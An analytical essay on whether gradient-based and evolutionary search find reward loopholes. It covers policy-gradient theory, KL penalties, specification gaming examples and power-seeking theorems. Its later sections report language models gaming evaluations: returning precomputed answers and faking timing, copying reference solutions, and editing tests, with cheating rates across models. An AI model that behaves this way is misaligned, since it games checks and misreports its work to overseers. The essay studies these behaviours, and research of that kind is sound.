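There are nevertheless theorems showing that policy gradient methods reach the global optimum. Agarwal and colleagues study policies that have a separate parameter for every action in every state, unlike a neural network, whose parameters each affect many states. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead.

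They prove that if training uses exact gradients and small enough steps, and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, the policy's value in every state approaches the best possible value. This result is surprisingly strong because the objective isn't concave (the equivalent of convexity for maximization). As in classification with an exponential loss, the parameters grow without bound, since a policy of this type can become fully certain of an action only in the limit.

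The result depends heavily on the condition about starting states. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor in which the agent always starts at one end, only one of four actions leads onward, and the only reward is at the far end. If the corridor has 602 states and the policy picks the onward action less than a quarter of the time in every state, their bound puts the length of the gradient below 10⁻⁷¹. Yet the policy's value is at least 75 short of the best, on a scale where no policy can exceed 601. In long enough corridors the higher derivatives are tiny too, so methods that use curvature to escape from flat regions don't help.

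If attempts instead start at random places, some begin next to the reward, so the agent can learn the last step first and work backward. Even when every attempt starts at the far end, other algorithms solve the corridor by deliberately seeking out unfamiliar states, in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with its length. The difficulty is specific to policy gradients, much as parities are hard for gradient descent but easy for Gaussian elimination.

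Agarwal and colleagues also prove an inequality that resembles the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. The policy's shortfall is at most a constant times a measure of how much improvement the gradient still allows, so a policy that can't improve locally is nearly optimal. But the constant is larger when training rarely visits the states that an optimal policy would visit. In supervised learning, enough extra width can keep the corresponding constant from growing too large, but extra width doesn't make an agent visit more states.

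For a real agent, starting attempts in every state would mean placing it in every situation it could ever be in. In Cotra's story about Magma, meeting the theorem's condition would require engineers to sometimes start Alex with the rating software already open and halfway edited. They have no reason to do this, except perhaps to test for the behavior, so the theorem does not establish whether ordinary training would find the exploit.

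Training can also take extremely long when the starting states are well covered. Agarwal and colleagues had no rate for their main theorem and conjectured that it was exponentially slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, confirmed this with an example that has at most three actions per state. Training starts from a uniformly random policy, begins its attempts in every state equally often, and uses exact gradients. Even so, the number of steps it needs to get within 0.07 of the best average value is at least

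(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

where |S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent has to look.

Their example is a chain of states with delayed rewards, in which learning in later states depends on learning in earlier ones. The time to learn the right behavior in one state grows at least as fast as the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state took 1,000 steps, this bound gives about 32,000 steps for the state two places later, 5.6 million for the state two places after that, and 13 billion for the state two places further on.

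This is a worst case that Li and colleagues designed to be difficult, and a different update rule avoids it. The ordinary gradient for an action is proportional to the action's current probability, so rare actions learn slowly even when the agent knows they are good. The natural policy gradient, a method related to PPO, removes this factor. For a single choice like the one in the maze, its update is

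new probability ∝ old probability × e^(ηA)

where A is the action's advantage, meaning how much more reward it brings than the policy's average. With η = 0.1, a single step raises the blueberry's probability from one in a million to about 2%. In general, Agarwal and colleagues show that this method gets within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, however many states and actions there are. With γ = 0.99, it takes at most 20,000 steps to get within 1 of the best value, when values can go up to 100.

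But the calculation assumes that the agent already knows A for the blueberry, and it can't know that without trying one or having some other source of information. A better optimizer makes an agent learn faster from what it has found, but gives it no information about what it hasn't found.

Engineers can also give the agent an incentive to explore. Agarwal and colleagues analyze a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, and prove that it makes the number of steps grow only polynomially, given adequate coverage. In the maze, such a penalty with a strength of 0.1 produces a gradient of 0.05 on θ toward the blueberry, about 500 times the gradient from the reward. The penalty would raise the probability of an unwanted action just as strongly, so engineers can use it freely in a simulated maze but not on a robot in a kitchen.

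### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Engineers who train language models usually do something closer to the opposite, by using the KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, π_ref:

J_β(π) = E_π[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact optimum that one can write down. For each possible answer y,

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

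where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same.

The optimal policy is thus the starting model with each answer reweighted according to its reward. In the maze, the blueberry's odds go up by a factor of e^(99/β). With β = 10, the factor is about 20,000 and the blueberry's probability is only about 2%. With β = 5, the factor is about 400 million and the probability is over 99%. The two fruits are equally likely when β is about 7.2. Even if training optimizes perfectly, a modest change in the penalty can therefore make a rare exploit occur nearly every time.

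This suggests a better version of argmax reasoning for such systems, which is to look for the behavior that scores highest after a deduction for how unlikely it was in the starting model. A behavior that began at one in a million needs 13.8β more reward than the ordinary behavior to become equally common. If the starting model gives a behavior a probability of exactly zero, no finite reward makes it part of the optimum.

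But the formula describes an optimum that training may not reach. With β = 5, the optimal policy nearly always chooses the blueberry, but a run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including one. Without one, the policy stays close to where it started. The penalty won't help the agent find the blueberry, since it pulls the probability back toward one in a million rather than toward an even split.

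### Learning from recorded behavior

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of what other agents did and doesn't act during training, which looks more like supervised learning. But the record contains no outcomes for actions that nobody took, so many offline methods are pessimistic and assume that unfamiliar actions turn out badly.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, because of this pessimism, agents still learned to perform well on many standard datasets when the researchers replaced every reward with zero, or even with the negative of the true reward. Suppose the record comes from walking robots and each recording ends when the robot falls. The agent has plenty of data about staying upright and none about what follows a fall. If the reward is zero everywhere but the agent assigns a value of −1 to anything outside the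 record, it does best by staying upright.

Argmax reasoning from the stated reward alone would have predicted these agents' behavior badly. When the reward is negated, the best-scoring policy does the task as badly as possible. The prediction fails because it uses the wrong objective, not because training failed to optimize. The algorithm was optimizing the stated reward together with its pessimistic guesses, and asking which policy scores best on that combination predicts the result fairly well.

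Some critics of AI risk arguments have cited this robustness as a reason for optimism. Others reply that a method which avoids anything new won't produce the abilities companies want, so companies will let their systems explore. The trained agents did go somewhat beyond their data, which partly answers this objection. A simulated one-legged robot learned to hop continuously, although many of the recorded attempts in its data ended in a fall.

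### Whether training adds abilities to a language model

Since 2025, researchers have debated the partly empirical question of whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches language models new ways to reason or mostly makes them more likely to give good answers they could already give. In this method, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem.

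Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^k. They used math, programming and visual reasoning problems to compare base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning.

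The trained models did better with one try, but on the math problems the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. On a harder set, some trained models were nearly 30% ahead of their base models with one try but fell behind as the number of tries grew.

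Training can have both effects at once. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Training raised the average score with one try from 11% to 45%. But with 256 tries, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

A base model could also reach a correct final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in a grade-school math set. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved, at least one of its solutions had valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The researchers also found that the base models were already reasonably likely to write the trained models' solutions. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and all fell well short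 of what the base model could do with 256 tries. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions let a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain part of this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by looking at GRPO, a common algorithm for such training. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a group of eight and a success rate of one in 1,000, this happens more than 99% of the time, so the model learns very little from the problems it most needs to improve on.

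In their remedy, the model first tried each problem 256 times, to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. In each of three rounds, they picked 10 problems of each kind, had a teacher write out structured solutions, and trained the model to imitate them. They then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They tested the method on three sets of math problems, using five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, it raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

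This supports the view that exploration is the bottleneck, since a few worked examples came with a large gain. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can find new abilities, because the teacher supplied what the model was missing. Cai and colleagues cite more direct evidence that it can, from research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. They also cite studies that found improvements when researchers judged the reasoning and not just the final answer.

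The two sides may disagree less than it seems. A language model normally gives every possible answer some positive probability, so in a strict sense training never adds an answer that the base model couldn't have given. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution in an astronomical number of tries, but reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number, 128 or 1,024. Whether an ability counts as new still depends on how many tries the test allows. If training raised a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two, the ability would almost certainly look new in a test with 256 tries, but only more reliable in a test with ten million. The increase matters to someone worried about what a deployed system will do, whether or not the ability counts as new.

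These experiments also used fairly small models, short single-answer tasks and the training methods of their time. Yue and colleagues don't claim to have found a permanent limit, and they suggest that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome it. Programs that learned board games by playing against themselves had already gone far beyond anything in their starting policies.

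The results suggest assessing arguments like Cotra's by looking at the starting model as well as the reward. Flattery is common enough in ordinary answers for training to strengthen it, whereas the model may never try editing the rating software during a short run. But in a run with ten million attempts, a one-in-a-million exploit would occur about ten times, and the first success can be enough for training to make it common. Engineers could estimate the risk by sampling the starting model many times before training and counting how often each exploit appears, though a count of zero wouldn't rule out an exploit that the model can reach through smaller, rewarded steps.

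## What the record of exploited objectives shows about local search

Trained systems sometimes score well in ways their designers did not intend, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. People who worry about AI often cite examples of it to show that training finds the loopholes in an objective. An example is evidence about local search only if a local search found the loophole. In some famous cases, an evolutionary algorithm found it by trying random changes. In others, reinforcement learning found it by strengthening whatever the agent did before a reward. In many recent cases, a trained language model produced the exploit while working on a task, with no change to its weights.

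### Evolved towers and a bug in Q*bert

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, keeps the best, and makes altered copies of them. Most copies resemble their parents, so the algorithm is usually a local search too, even though it doesn't need a gradient. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such algorithms surprising the people who ran them.

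In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, together with small networks that controlled their joints. He wanted them to move over land, so he scored them by their average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to get further.

A search that takes small steps could easily find this exploit because each small increase in a tower's height raises its score a little. If a tower pivots at its foot as it falls, its center moves sideways by about half its height. A 2-meter tower therefore averages about 0.1 meters per second over the ten seconds, and a 4-meter tower averages about 0.2. Walking is harder to find because it needs limbs and a controller that work together, and half of a walking gait may score nothing. Sims closed the loophole by letting the creatures settle before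 he started measuring.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a case from the Atari game Q*bert. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained a network with about 1.7 million weights to play it. At each step, their algorithm added random noise to the weights to make 798 variants, played a game with each, and moved the weights toward a weighted average of the 50 best. They compared it with an OpenAI algorithm that uses the variants' scores to approximate a policy gradient, so evolution and reinforcement learning are closely related here.

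One of the trained networks completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game did not advance to the next level and kept awarding points. The network could earn almost a million points this way, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

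Individual runs are less impressive. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report three full training runs of their algorithm on Q*bert. One averaged about 263,000 points over 30 test games, and the other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. In the best run, the search found a loophole worth almost a million points a game, but the network failed to use it and scored low in 22 of the 30 games, which differed only in how they started.

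On two other games, most runs settled on similar mediocre strategies, and on all the games progress tended to stall for long periods at local optima. The experiments therefore support both sides of the dispute, because a local search found a bug that people had missed for decades but also got stuck as critics of argmax reasoning would expect.

### A boat that didn't finish its race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored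 on average 20% higher than human players.

The post doesn't name the training algorithm, but we can trace how a policy gradient would teach the boat to circle. Suppose each target is worth 10 points and a boat that completes the course hits 30 of them, for 300 points. At first the boat steers almost at random. When it happens to hit a target, the update makes the steering that led there more likely. In the lagoon, a boat that has hit one target can reach two more by turning, so it learns to turn. By the time it has come around, the first target has reappeared, and it earns 10 more points by continuing to turn. Each additional circle earns 30 more points, so twelve circles earn 360, which is 20% more than completing the course.

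An untrained boat that starts in the lagoon never has to give up points to learn to circle. It also gets no points for crossing the finish line, so no reward specifically reinforces that action. A boat that could already complete the course might have kept racing, since leaving the course for a single circle could lose it more points than it gained. OpenAI suggested having agents imitate people instead, because most people would try to complete the race.

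In a later discussion of the boat, DeepMind (2020) calls the targets a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they have a special form, known as potential-based. Leaving out discounting, a potential-based reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is some measure of progress, such as distance covered along the course. A boat that goes around in a circle returns to the same value of Φ, so its gains and losses add up to zero. The CoastRunners targets pay again on every lap of the lagoon and never take anything back.

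Alex Turner objects to comparing the boat to a future AI that takes control of its own reward. He argues that training directly reinforced the boat for going in circles, whereas people who worry about the future AI usually imagine it deciding to pursue reward without any earlier reward for doing so. Turner considers these different phenomena with different causes. Others see the boat as proof that local search readily finds loopholes.

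These readings are compatible. Turner is right that the boat isn't evidence for reward-seeking motives, since an agent that knows nothing about races or scores can still learn to turn left. But policy gradients find every behavior through direct reinforcement, so his explanation doesn't suggest that local search would miss a harmful way to score well. The boat is evidence against a broad version of the search objection but is irrelevant to the motive objection. "Readily" is still an overstatement, because this loophole was unusually easy to find. Ordinary steering could reach it, and it gave rewards every few seconds.

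### Language models during training

Some of the evidence from large-scale training comes from programming tasks, where a program tests the model's code and rewards the model if the code passes. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used training environments like those the company uses for its real models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) summarize the result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, saying that models that found reward hacks while training on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated situations.

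This experiment is much better evidence about training than a test of a finished model would be, because gradient updates made the exploits common. But MacDiarmid and colleagues had first told the model about such hacks, in extra training documents or in the prompt, which raised the chance that it would try one. The experiment shows that training strengthens an exploit the model already knows about, but it is weaker evidence of how often a model would come across one unaided.

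Companies have also run into the problem without deliberately setting it up. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) mentions a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek that agents in its production training looked for answers by routes the engineers hadn't intended. The engineers responded by restricting access to files and networks. The developers of another model, MiMo-V2.6, use a separate agent to search their training environments for leaks. These reports suggest that exploits are a routine problem in training, though they don't give the share of runs affected.

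Training a language model in this way combines two searches. The model generates attempts, sometimes by reasoning about how a test works, and the gradient makes the successful ones more common. The boat had to hit its targets by accident, but a language model can read the test and work out a way around it. This kind of training may therefore easily reach a loophole that random exploration would almost never find.

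### Exploits that a finished model devises

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, describes how OpenAI's o3 behaved on programming and research tasks. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program instead found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed. The program also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user intended, and o3 answered no every time.

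METR's tests don't reward the model or update its weights, so gradient descent didn't find this exploit during the task. METR treats the behavior as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training, which may well be true. But o3 might have learned this type of exploit in training, or it might have learned to program well and pursue high scores, and then worked out the exploit itself during the task.

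Some of METR's findings suggest that o3 worked out how to cheat during the task itself. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST tasks and more than 43 times as often on the RE-Bench tasks. METR's first explanation is that the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to exploit and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the two sets used different supporting software.

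Another finding supports the opposite conclusion. In one RE-Bench task, o3 often assumed that it could read stored answers to some contest problems and tried to do so, but no answers were stored. A model that reasoned carefully about its situation wouldn't do this, but one that had been rewarded for similar tricks in training might do it from habit. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking for this reason.

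*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers clearer evidence that models can search for exploits without any change to their weights. The researchers had language models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, and left the solution where a model could find it. Models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found it, and once they had cheated they were much more likely to cheat again. This looks a lot like reinforcement learning, but it took place entirely in the model's memory of the games.

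Cases like these are therefore weak evidence about what gradient descent can find. If the model came up with the exploit itself, gradient descent only had to produce a capable model that would use exploits. That is still a success for local search, but a different one from finding a particular loophole by adjusting weights. Engineers could often tell the two apart by saving copies of the model throughout training and counting how often each copy used each exploit. A rise in one specific exploit, in the environment that rewards it, would suggest that the training updates were responsible.

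Exploits devised during a task can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate of 71 hours had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

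METR considers none of these numbers robust. They differ by a factor of more than 20 for the same model on the same tasks, so the model's score on long tasks was a very poor guide to its ability. None of them shows whether the model learned the exploits in training or invented them.

### Lists without a denominator

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, and her colleagues maintain a public list of specification gaming examples. The list shows that exploitation happens and what forms it takes. It can't show how often exploitation happens, because it leaves out the training runs in which a system did what its designers wanted or failed to find a loophole.

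The collection by Lehman and colleagues is selective by design. They asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. They write that a mismatch between the intended goal and the measured one is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people. They may be right about surprises, but we can't infer from this what share of all experiments have such a mismatch.

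Lists can also understate the problem because they omit exploits that nobody noticed. METR compared two ways of catching cheating in a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An inspection of unusually high scores found three cases, and a review of the transcripts by another language model found four. Two cases were on both lists, so the two methods found five in total. If each method misses cases independently of the other, a standard estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 / 2, or six. If both tend to miss subtle cases, the total could be much higher.

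### Studies that count

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents with standard gradient-based methods and varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the agents got larger, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at some size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

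In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short average journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars on the highway go 30 meters per second if nobody merges and 27 if the agent's car does, while the agent's car goes 25. Merging then gives an average speed of 26.9, and stopping gives 28.5. The stopped car never arrives, so the average journey gets longer.

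Under the same reward, some networks found this loophole and others missed it. Stopping a car seems easy for even a small network to represent, so the small networks may have been capable of it but not reached it in training. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it varied the size of the networks and not the quality of the search.

Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real objectives fail, but it does show that a wrong objective doesn't always lead to worse behavior in larger agents. The count also depends on what one varies. Neither Atari proxy is among the five, but training longer on one of them first raised the true reward and then lowered it, much as in the overoptimization experiments with language models.

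*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often finished language models cheat when given the chance. It changes the tests in two sets of programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating. A prediction based only on what scores best would be that models always cheat. With one test changed per problem, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks that involved repairing large pieces of real software, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems.

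Instructions made a large difference too. On a version of the short problems with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and point out flawed tests. The weights and the tests were the same in both conditions. On the software repair tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to hand the problem to a human lowered its cheating from 54% to 9%. But METR found that telling o3 not to cheat on one task had almost no effect.

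More recent studies report exploitation rates from zero to over three quarters. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered these rates by only about six percentage points. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less, but it couldn't rule out that cheating had only shifted to harder problems.

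Luo and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, examined 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests and looked for evidence that the model had knowingly bypassed the task. A common method was to find the reference solution in a project's stored history. On a set of software problems called SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation changed sharply between models:

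| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24.5% | Fable 5: 73.5% | Fable 5.1: 11.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 1.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

These rates include only tasks that a model passed, so if a model stops cheating on a problem it can't solve and fails it, that problem drops out of the calculation. This explains only a little of the fall in Anthropic's rate, because on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 66.7%. GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it apparently solved most of them honestly. Luo and colleagues warn that they didn't standardize the models' access to the internet or to project histories, so differences in opportunity to cheat may account for some of the changes.

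An honest solution and a copied one both get full marks on these tests, so a forecaster can't use the score to predict which one a model will produce. Similarly, a training loss of zero doesn't determine which of many solutions a network has learned. On the impossible tasks, only cheating passes, yet GPT-5's cheating rate varied from 1% to 92% with the wording of the instructions. Neither result directly tests whether training reaches an optimum, because the models weren't training on these tasks. But they show that the highest-scoring behavior on a test is often a poor prediction of what a trained model will do there.

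### Missed loopholes and better ones

People usually learn that a search has missed a loophole only when another search finds it. Without the one lucky run on Q*bert, nobody would have known that the other two had missed a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' reimplementation of OpenAI's algorithm also missed the bug in all three of its full runs, which averaged between 4,300 and 12,775 points. In Pan and colleagues' Atari experiments, some agents found a bug that held their plane still at the start of a level, which earned a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting. Other agents with the same reward learned to fly better instead. Such misses may be very common, since most would leave no trace.

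It is harder still to know whether a system has found the best possible loophole. DeepMind writes that the CoastRunners reward made going in circles the optimal policy, but OpenAI had shown only that circling scored higher than finishing the race. The boat kept crashing and catching fire, so circling more cleanly might have scored more, and the game may have had better exploits elsewhere.

If a score has a known maximum, researchers can at least tell when a system has reached it. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to repair software. It scored each candidate program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing.

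This deletion is close to the tampering in Cotra's story about Magma, and a blind search found it without any planning. But the population reached the maximum of its objective by an accident that selection couldn't reinforce. The deletion gave every other program a perfect score too, so the program responsible gained no advantage over its rivals.

Where several loopholes are available, different models often prefer different ones. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) studied agents that run machine learning experiments. No agent cheated on a set of math competition problems, which seem to have offered no way to cheat. On tasks with loopholes, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, cheated most, and in 22 of 24 instances they wrote training data based on the test questions. OpenAI's models rarely cheated, and in three of four instances they repeated the same experiment with different random seeds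 and kept the best score. If every model had found the highest-scoring exploit, their methods would probably have been more similar, unless several exploits raised scores equally.

A controlled experiment could measure how often agents miss valuable loopholes, which the lists leave out. Engineers could plant several loopholes in a training environment, some more valuable and others easier to reach, and train many agents from different starting weights. If argmax reasoning is right, most agents will end up using the most valuable loophole. If the critics are right about local search, most will use one that was easy to reach from where they started, and will often miss valuable ones further away.

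## What the power-seeking theorems assume about optimality

Bostrom argued informally that staying in existence and acquiring resources would help with almost any final goal. Alex Turner and his colleagues later proved theorems along these lines, beginning with agents that always follow the best possible policy. The theorems need that assumption much less than the first version suggests, which matters because critics of argmax reasoning could otherwise set them aside as irrelevant to networks trained by SGD. The theorems depend far more on how likely a trained agent is to have one goal rather than another.

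### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, in which the world has a finite number of states and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function R gives every state a number. Let V\*_R(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect starting from state s. Then

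POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E denotes the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and multiplying by the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and collects the same reward at every step, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. In a room with two states, where the agent can stay in whichever it prefers, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. This definition of power does not involve other people, and an agent can gain this kind of power without taking any from them.

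Gaining power isn't always the best move for an optimal agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state gives it three places to end up, including both that the other state offers. The agent needs to go there only if the third place is the best, which happens for one in three random reward functions. For the others, going through the more powerful state is a longer route to the best place.

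### Counting reward functions

There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues count them in groups. Each group, called an orbit, contains every reward function you can get by reassigning one function's rewards among the states. When they write that most reward functions favor going right over going left, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many functions favor right as favor left.

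The proofs of such statements use a symmetry condition. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after going left into something it could do after going right, and that the agent has no other way to reach those states. Then, whenever a reward function favors left, swapping the rewards of those pairs gives one that favors right. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favor right as favor left.

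The exact symmetry is hard to find in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues can prove more about agents that care only about their long-run average reward, because that average depends only on the pattern of states an agent settles into forever. In their Pac-Man example, going left leads straight into a ghost. Death is one such pattern, while the other directions lead to thousands, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost. These functions assign arbitrary values to states, and most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

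*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces the game to three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table gives the chance of survival for four kinds of agent. The second kind picks its best outcome 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. The last picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

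| Death, cherry, apple | Picks the best | Picks the best 60% of the time | Picks the worst | Accepts 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The optimal agent survives in four of the six arrangements. The 60% agent is far from optimal, but it is also more likely to survive than to die in four of the six. The same is true of an agent that always chooses what it likes least. The agent that settles for 3 or more never favors death, though it is often indifferent.

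### Retargetability instead of optimality

The property these agents share is what Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. Let θ be the settings that steer an agent's decisions, such as its utilities, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that it chooses an outcome in the set A. The agent is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ, a fixed way of reshuffling θ, such that

p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

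The same reshuffle turns any settings that favor A into settings that favor B. If n reshuffles do this and never give the same result, at least n times as many members of each orbit favor B as favor A. In the small version of Pac-Man, one can swap death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's, so n is 2. An agent that always picks death isn't retargetable, because reshuffling its utilities never changes what it does.

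Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Their examples include taking the best of k random options, and Taylor's quantilizer if its base distribution treats all outcomes alike. Taylor intended the base distribution to come from ordinary behavior. If that behavior rarely includes resisting shutdown, her bound limits how often the quantilizer resists, no matter how many utility functions favor resisting.

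In every column of the table, the chance of survival averages exactly two thirds over the six arrangements, because reshuffling puts death in each position equally often and the agent considers only utilities. An agent that ignored its utilities and chose at random would also survive two thirds of the time. The tendency to survive therefore comes from the fact that two of the three outcomes are survival. Skill determines how much the agent's choice depends on its utilities but doesn't change the average.

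### What they prove about Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids deadly traps, to examine what this means for learned behavior. Their claims about the game range from proofs to guesses.

One proof does concern a very simple kind of learning. The player has five first actions: up, down, left, right and jump. An agent tries them repeatedly, usually choosing the one with the best record and sometimes choosing at random, and finally keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. In each orbit, the reward functions that make the agent more likely to learn one of the other four actions than "down" outnumber those that make "down" more likely by at least four to one.

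They also prove a result about the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room than if it stays. An agent that always brings about the screen with the highest reward will therefore leave the room under most reward functions. If leaving made 50 times as many screens possible, at least 50 out of every 51 reward functions in an orbit would make leaving optimal. But this agent would need something like an exhaustive search over 1,000 steps of play, and they acknowledge that nobody trains agents this way.

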